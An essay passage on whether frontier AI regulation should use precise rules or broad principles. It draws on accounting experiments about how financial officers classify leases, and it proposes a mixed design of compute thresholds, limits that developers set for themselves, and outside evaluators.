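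Agoglia, Doupnik and Tsakumis (2011), in *Principles-Based versus Rules-Based Accounting Standards*, tested these predictions on chief financial officers, who read a case about a lease and decided how to classify it. A "capital" lease put the property and the debt on the company's balance sheet, while an "operating" lease kept both off and so was the aggressive choice. The researchers varied how precise the accounting standard was and how strong the company's audit committee was (the directors who oversee its accounts).

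The officers were less likely to report aggressively under the less precise standard. They also agreed with one another more, despite the usual complaint that people interpret principles differently. A strong audit committee reduced aggressive reporting under the precise standard but made no difference under the less precise one.

The likely explanation is that the officers expected to have to justify their choices. Suppose the threshold is 75 percent of a machine's useful life and the lease runs for 74 percent. An officer can settle the question by pointing to the threshold. Without it, she has to persuade an auditor that 74 percent is not "the major part" of the machine's life. In response to follow-up questions from Agoglia and colleagues, the officers said they worried about defending their choices to regulators when the standard was less precise.

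Real companies had already behaved this way after a US standard required them to put capital leases on the balance sheet. Companies that had relied heavily on capital leases then reported far fewer of them and more operating leases, according to a 1988 study by Imhoff and Thomas cited in *Standard Precision and Aggressive Financial Reporting* by Hunter, Rose and colleagues.

Hunter and colleagues also ran a modified version of the lease experiment. Their 135 participants prepared financial statements for a living, and more than half were chief financial officers. Some read that a lease was a capital lease if it lasted for more than 75 percent of the property's useful life, while others read that it had to last "for the major part of" that life. The researchers also varied the managers' pay, so that managers could sell their company shares at any time in one version and had to hold them for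 five years in the other.

When managers could sell immediately, the precise standard led to more flattering accounts, as before. When they had to wait five years, it led to less flattering accounts than the vague one. Hunter and colleagues had predicted this reversal, reasoning that people with long-term incentives would think less about regulators and more about the company's own goals, so the fear of having to justify a judgment made under the vague standard would no longer hold them back.

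Participants in every group also cut about $1 million on average from the company's research budget, which helped it reach its earnings target. Changing the wording of the lease standard did not prevent these cuts. An AI company under pressure to release a model could similarly keep to a strict limit on one test and save time on work that no rule covers.

Two other experiments that Hunter and colleagues describe had similar results to the original one. Psaros and Trotman (2004) asked whether a company should include another firm in its accounts, and found slightly more self-serving answers under rules than under principles. Peytcheva (2018) showed people a picture that could be seen as a duck or a rabbit, and paid them more for answering "rabbit". When the picture was fairly clear, it made no difference whether the guidelines were rules or principles. When it was more ambiguous, fewer people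 answered "rabbit" under principles than under rules.

### Do these results apply to AI developers?

The lease decision resembles one that AI developers make after testing a model. They must decide whether to classify the model as dangerous, and they would usually prefer not to. If the threshold is completing 50 percent of a set of simulated cyberattacks, a developer whose model completes 49 percent can easily justify not classifying it as dangerous. That decision is much harder to justify if the developer must hold back any model with "dangerous" cyber abilities.

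A principle is harder to evade only if someone will ask how it was applied. A financial officer knows that auditors will examine the accounts every year and that a regulator may do so later. A developer that uses the NIST framework has no such reviewer, although one that signed the safety chapter of the EU code does. The accounting results therefore support giving developers a principle together with a well-informed reviewer, not a principle alone. The experiment with the software engineers' code of ethics was closer to testing a principle alone, and the code had no visible effect.

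The reversal under long-term pay makes the results harder to apply to AI companies. A company racing a competitor to release a model looks like the short-term version of the experiment, but employees who cannot sell their shares for years look more like the long-term version. Many people at AI companies are in both positions at once. A researcher could run a similar experiment with AI safety staff, giving them a borderline test result and varying the release deadline, the reviewer and the wording of the policy.

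In *Social norms, self-interest and ambiguity of legal norms*, Feldman and Harel (2008) tested willingness to obey the law more generally. Rules and standards had different effects on compliance when participants had information about social norms, and similar effects when they did not.

This matters for AI because developers know a lot about one another from reading competitors' safety frameworks and model reports, and from staff moving between companies. A developer that has to take "reasonable" precautions will look at what its competitors do, so the same wording could lead to more or less careful testing from year to year. A regulator that relies on a principle should therefore pay attention to which practices become public. Feldman and Harel's experiments concerned individuals, though, and may not apply to companies, which decide through committees, lawyers and budgets.

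### Should frontier AI regulation start with principles?

In *From Principles to Rules*, Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) recommend that governments begin with binding principles for the most advanced ("frontier") models, such as a duty to reduce their risks to an acceptable level. Regulators and independent evaluators would closely oversee how developers carried out this duty, and governments would urgently hire the experts needed for this oversight. The law would become more specific as good practice emerged.

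The proposed oversight is demanding. Before releasing a model, a developer might have to submit a safety case, which is a structured argument, with evidence, that the model is safe enough. Regulators would need the power to correct practices that violated the principles, and some officials might work permanently in developers' offices.

Schuett and colleagues would choose the level of detail separately for each duty. They think governments can already write a specific rule about which categories of information developers must report. But they want even voluntary standards for auditing training data to stay general, because researchers do not yet understand all the ways data can make a model dangerous.

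They base the recommendation on seven assumptions:

- people understand the risks poorly, and the risks change fast
- many safety practices are new
- developers are best placed to improve those practices
- developers' incentives differ from the public interest
- regulators have limited expertise and information
- regulators can judge a company's practices better than they can write detailed rules
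- developers can cope with legal uncertainty

If one or more of these assumptions is wrong, they accept that more rules might be better. They also admit that the assumption about incentives could support either rules or principles. A company that puts profit first may abuse a principle by interpreting it in its own favor, but it may also comply with a rule only superficially or look for a loophole, as Volkswagen did with diesel emissions tests.

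US regulation of nuclear power moved in the opposite direction. Regulators started with detailed requirements for power plants, but these were burdensome and had not prevented the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, so from the 1990s the regulator relied more on principles. Schuett and colleagues point out that the first nuclear regulators knew more than the industry did, because the US military had developed the technology, whereas most AI expertise is inside the companies.

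Other people want hard limits immediately. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling on AI laboratories to stop training systems "more powerful than GPT-4" for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if they refused. The leading developers continued training. An inspector could not have checked whether a system exceeded the letter's limit, because the letter did not define how to measure a model's power. A limit on training compute would solve that problem. Schuett and colleagues list it among the options for a regime with more rules, along with bans on particular capabilities and a list of permitted training methods.

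The best argument for a hard limit is that a small regulator can more easily check whether a company used more than a certain amount of computing than find the flaw in a 200-page safety case written by people who know the model better. A limit also applies before the first disaster, whereas it may not be clear what a principle requires until after one. Schuett and colleagues argue, however, that rules written too early are unlikely to make models safe enough without also preventing good uses. A compute limit would stop a harmless medical model above the line and allow a dangerous model just below it.

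The disagreement is mostly about the sixth assumption. If officials can tell a good safety case from a bad one, principles let them respond to risks that nobody foresaw. If they can't, a principle leaves the decision with the developer, and even a crude limit may be safer. Schuett and colleagues argue for their assumption but do not test it. A regulator could test it by adding serious errors to some of a set of safety cases and counting how many its staff find when they review the set.

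### A mixed design

In one common arrangement, a law uses a numerical threshold to determine which companies it covers and a principle to set out what they must do. Each company then writes its own measurable limits, and someone outside the company checks them. Schuett and colleagues propose much of this, with compute only as a first filter, and the EU's rules for the most capable models follow a similar pattern.

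Kaplow's arithmetic helps to explain why thresholds work better for deciding which companies a law covers than for limiting dangerous capabilities. Suppose 2,000 companies train models and need to know whether a law covers them. A numerical threshold that saves each company $5,000 saves $10 million in total, five times the $2 million it cost to draft. If the law covers 20 of those companies and each releases three models a year, a government limit on dangerous capabilities would apply to 60 releases a year. If that limit also cost $2 million to draft, saved $5,000 per release and became outdated after two years, it would have saved only $600,000.

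Letting the company write the limit avoids part of this problem. The company sets the limit after the statute passes but before the conduct it governs, so engineers know in advance what to do, and the company can change an outdated number without waiting for a legislature. For example, a company writes in January that it will hold back any model that completes more than 40 of 100 simulated break-ins. In June its new model completes 38, so it prepares to release the model. An outside evaluator repeats the test and gets 44, so anyone can see that the release would break the company's own policy.

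The evaluator has checked only whether the company kept to its limit. Judging whether 40 was a sensible limit is harder, and a company that chose 80 would have passed both tests. Someone therefore needs the authority to reject the limit itself and enough expertise to know when to do so.

The numerical threshold for coverage has more evidence behind it than any other part of this design. Developers can calculate their training compute, and there is no clear sign that they made models smaller to avoid the EU's threshold. New York City defined coverage in words, which made its rule much easier for employers to escape.

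The accounting experiments give some support for combining a principle with a reviewer, at least for people with short-term incentives. The evidence on limits that companies write for themselves is mixed. A deadline got several companies to publish safety frameworks, but most of the limits in them were too vague for an outsider to check.

The outside check has the least direct evidence in AI, because European officials sent their first formal requests only in August 2026. The closest comparison comes from Agoglia and colleagues' experiments, in which the audit committee restrained financial officers only when the standard was precise. A company's numerical limit is a precise standard, so a strong reviewer should matter there too. But an audit committee can see a company's books and question its managers, while an AI evaluator often has only the access the developer chooses to give.

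A regulator could also use the design to decide when to replace a principle with a threshold. Suppose six developers must file their limits for the same standard test. If the limits range from 20 to 80 percent, no single number would suit all six, and the regulator should probably wait. If five of the six fall between 38 and 42 percent for two years running, the developers already largely agree, and the regulator could adopt 40 percent with little disruption. It would first need to make sure that they had not all copied the most lenient developer.
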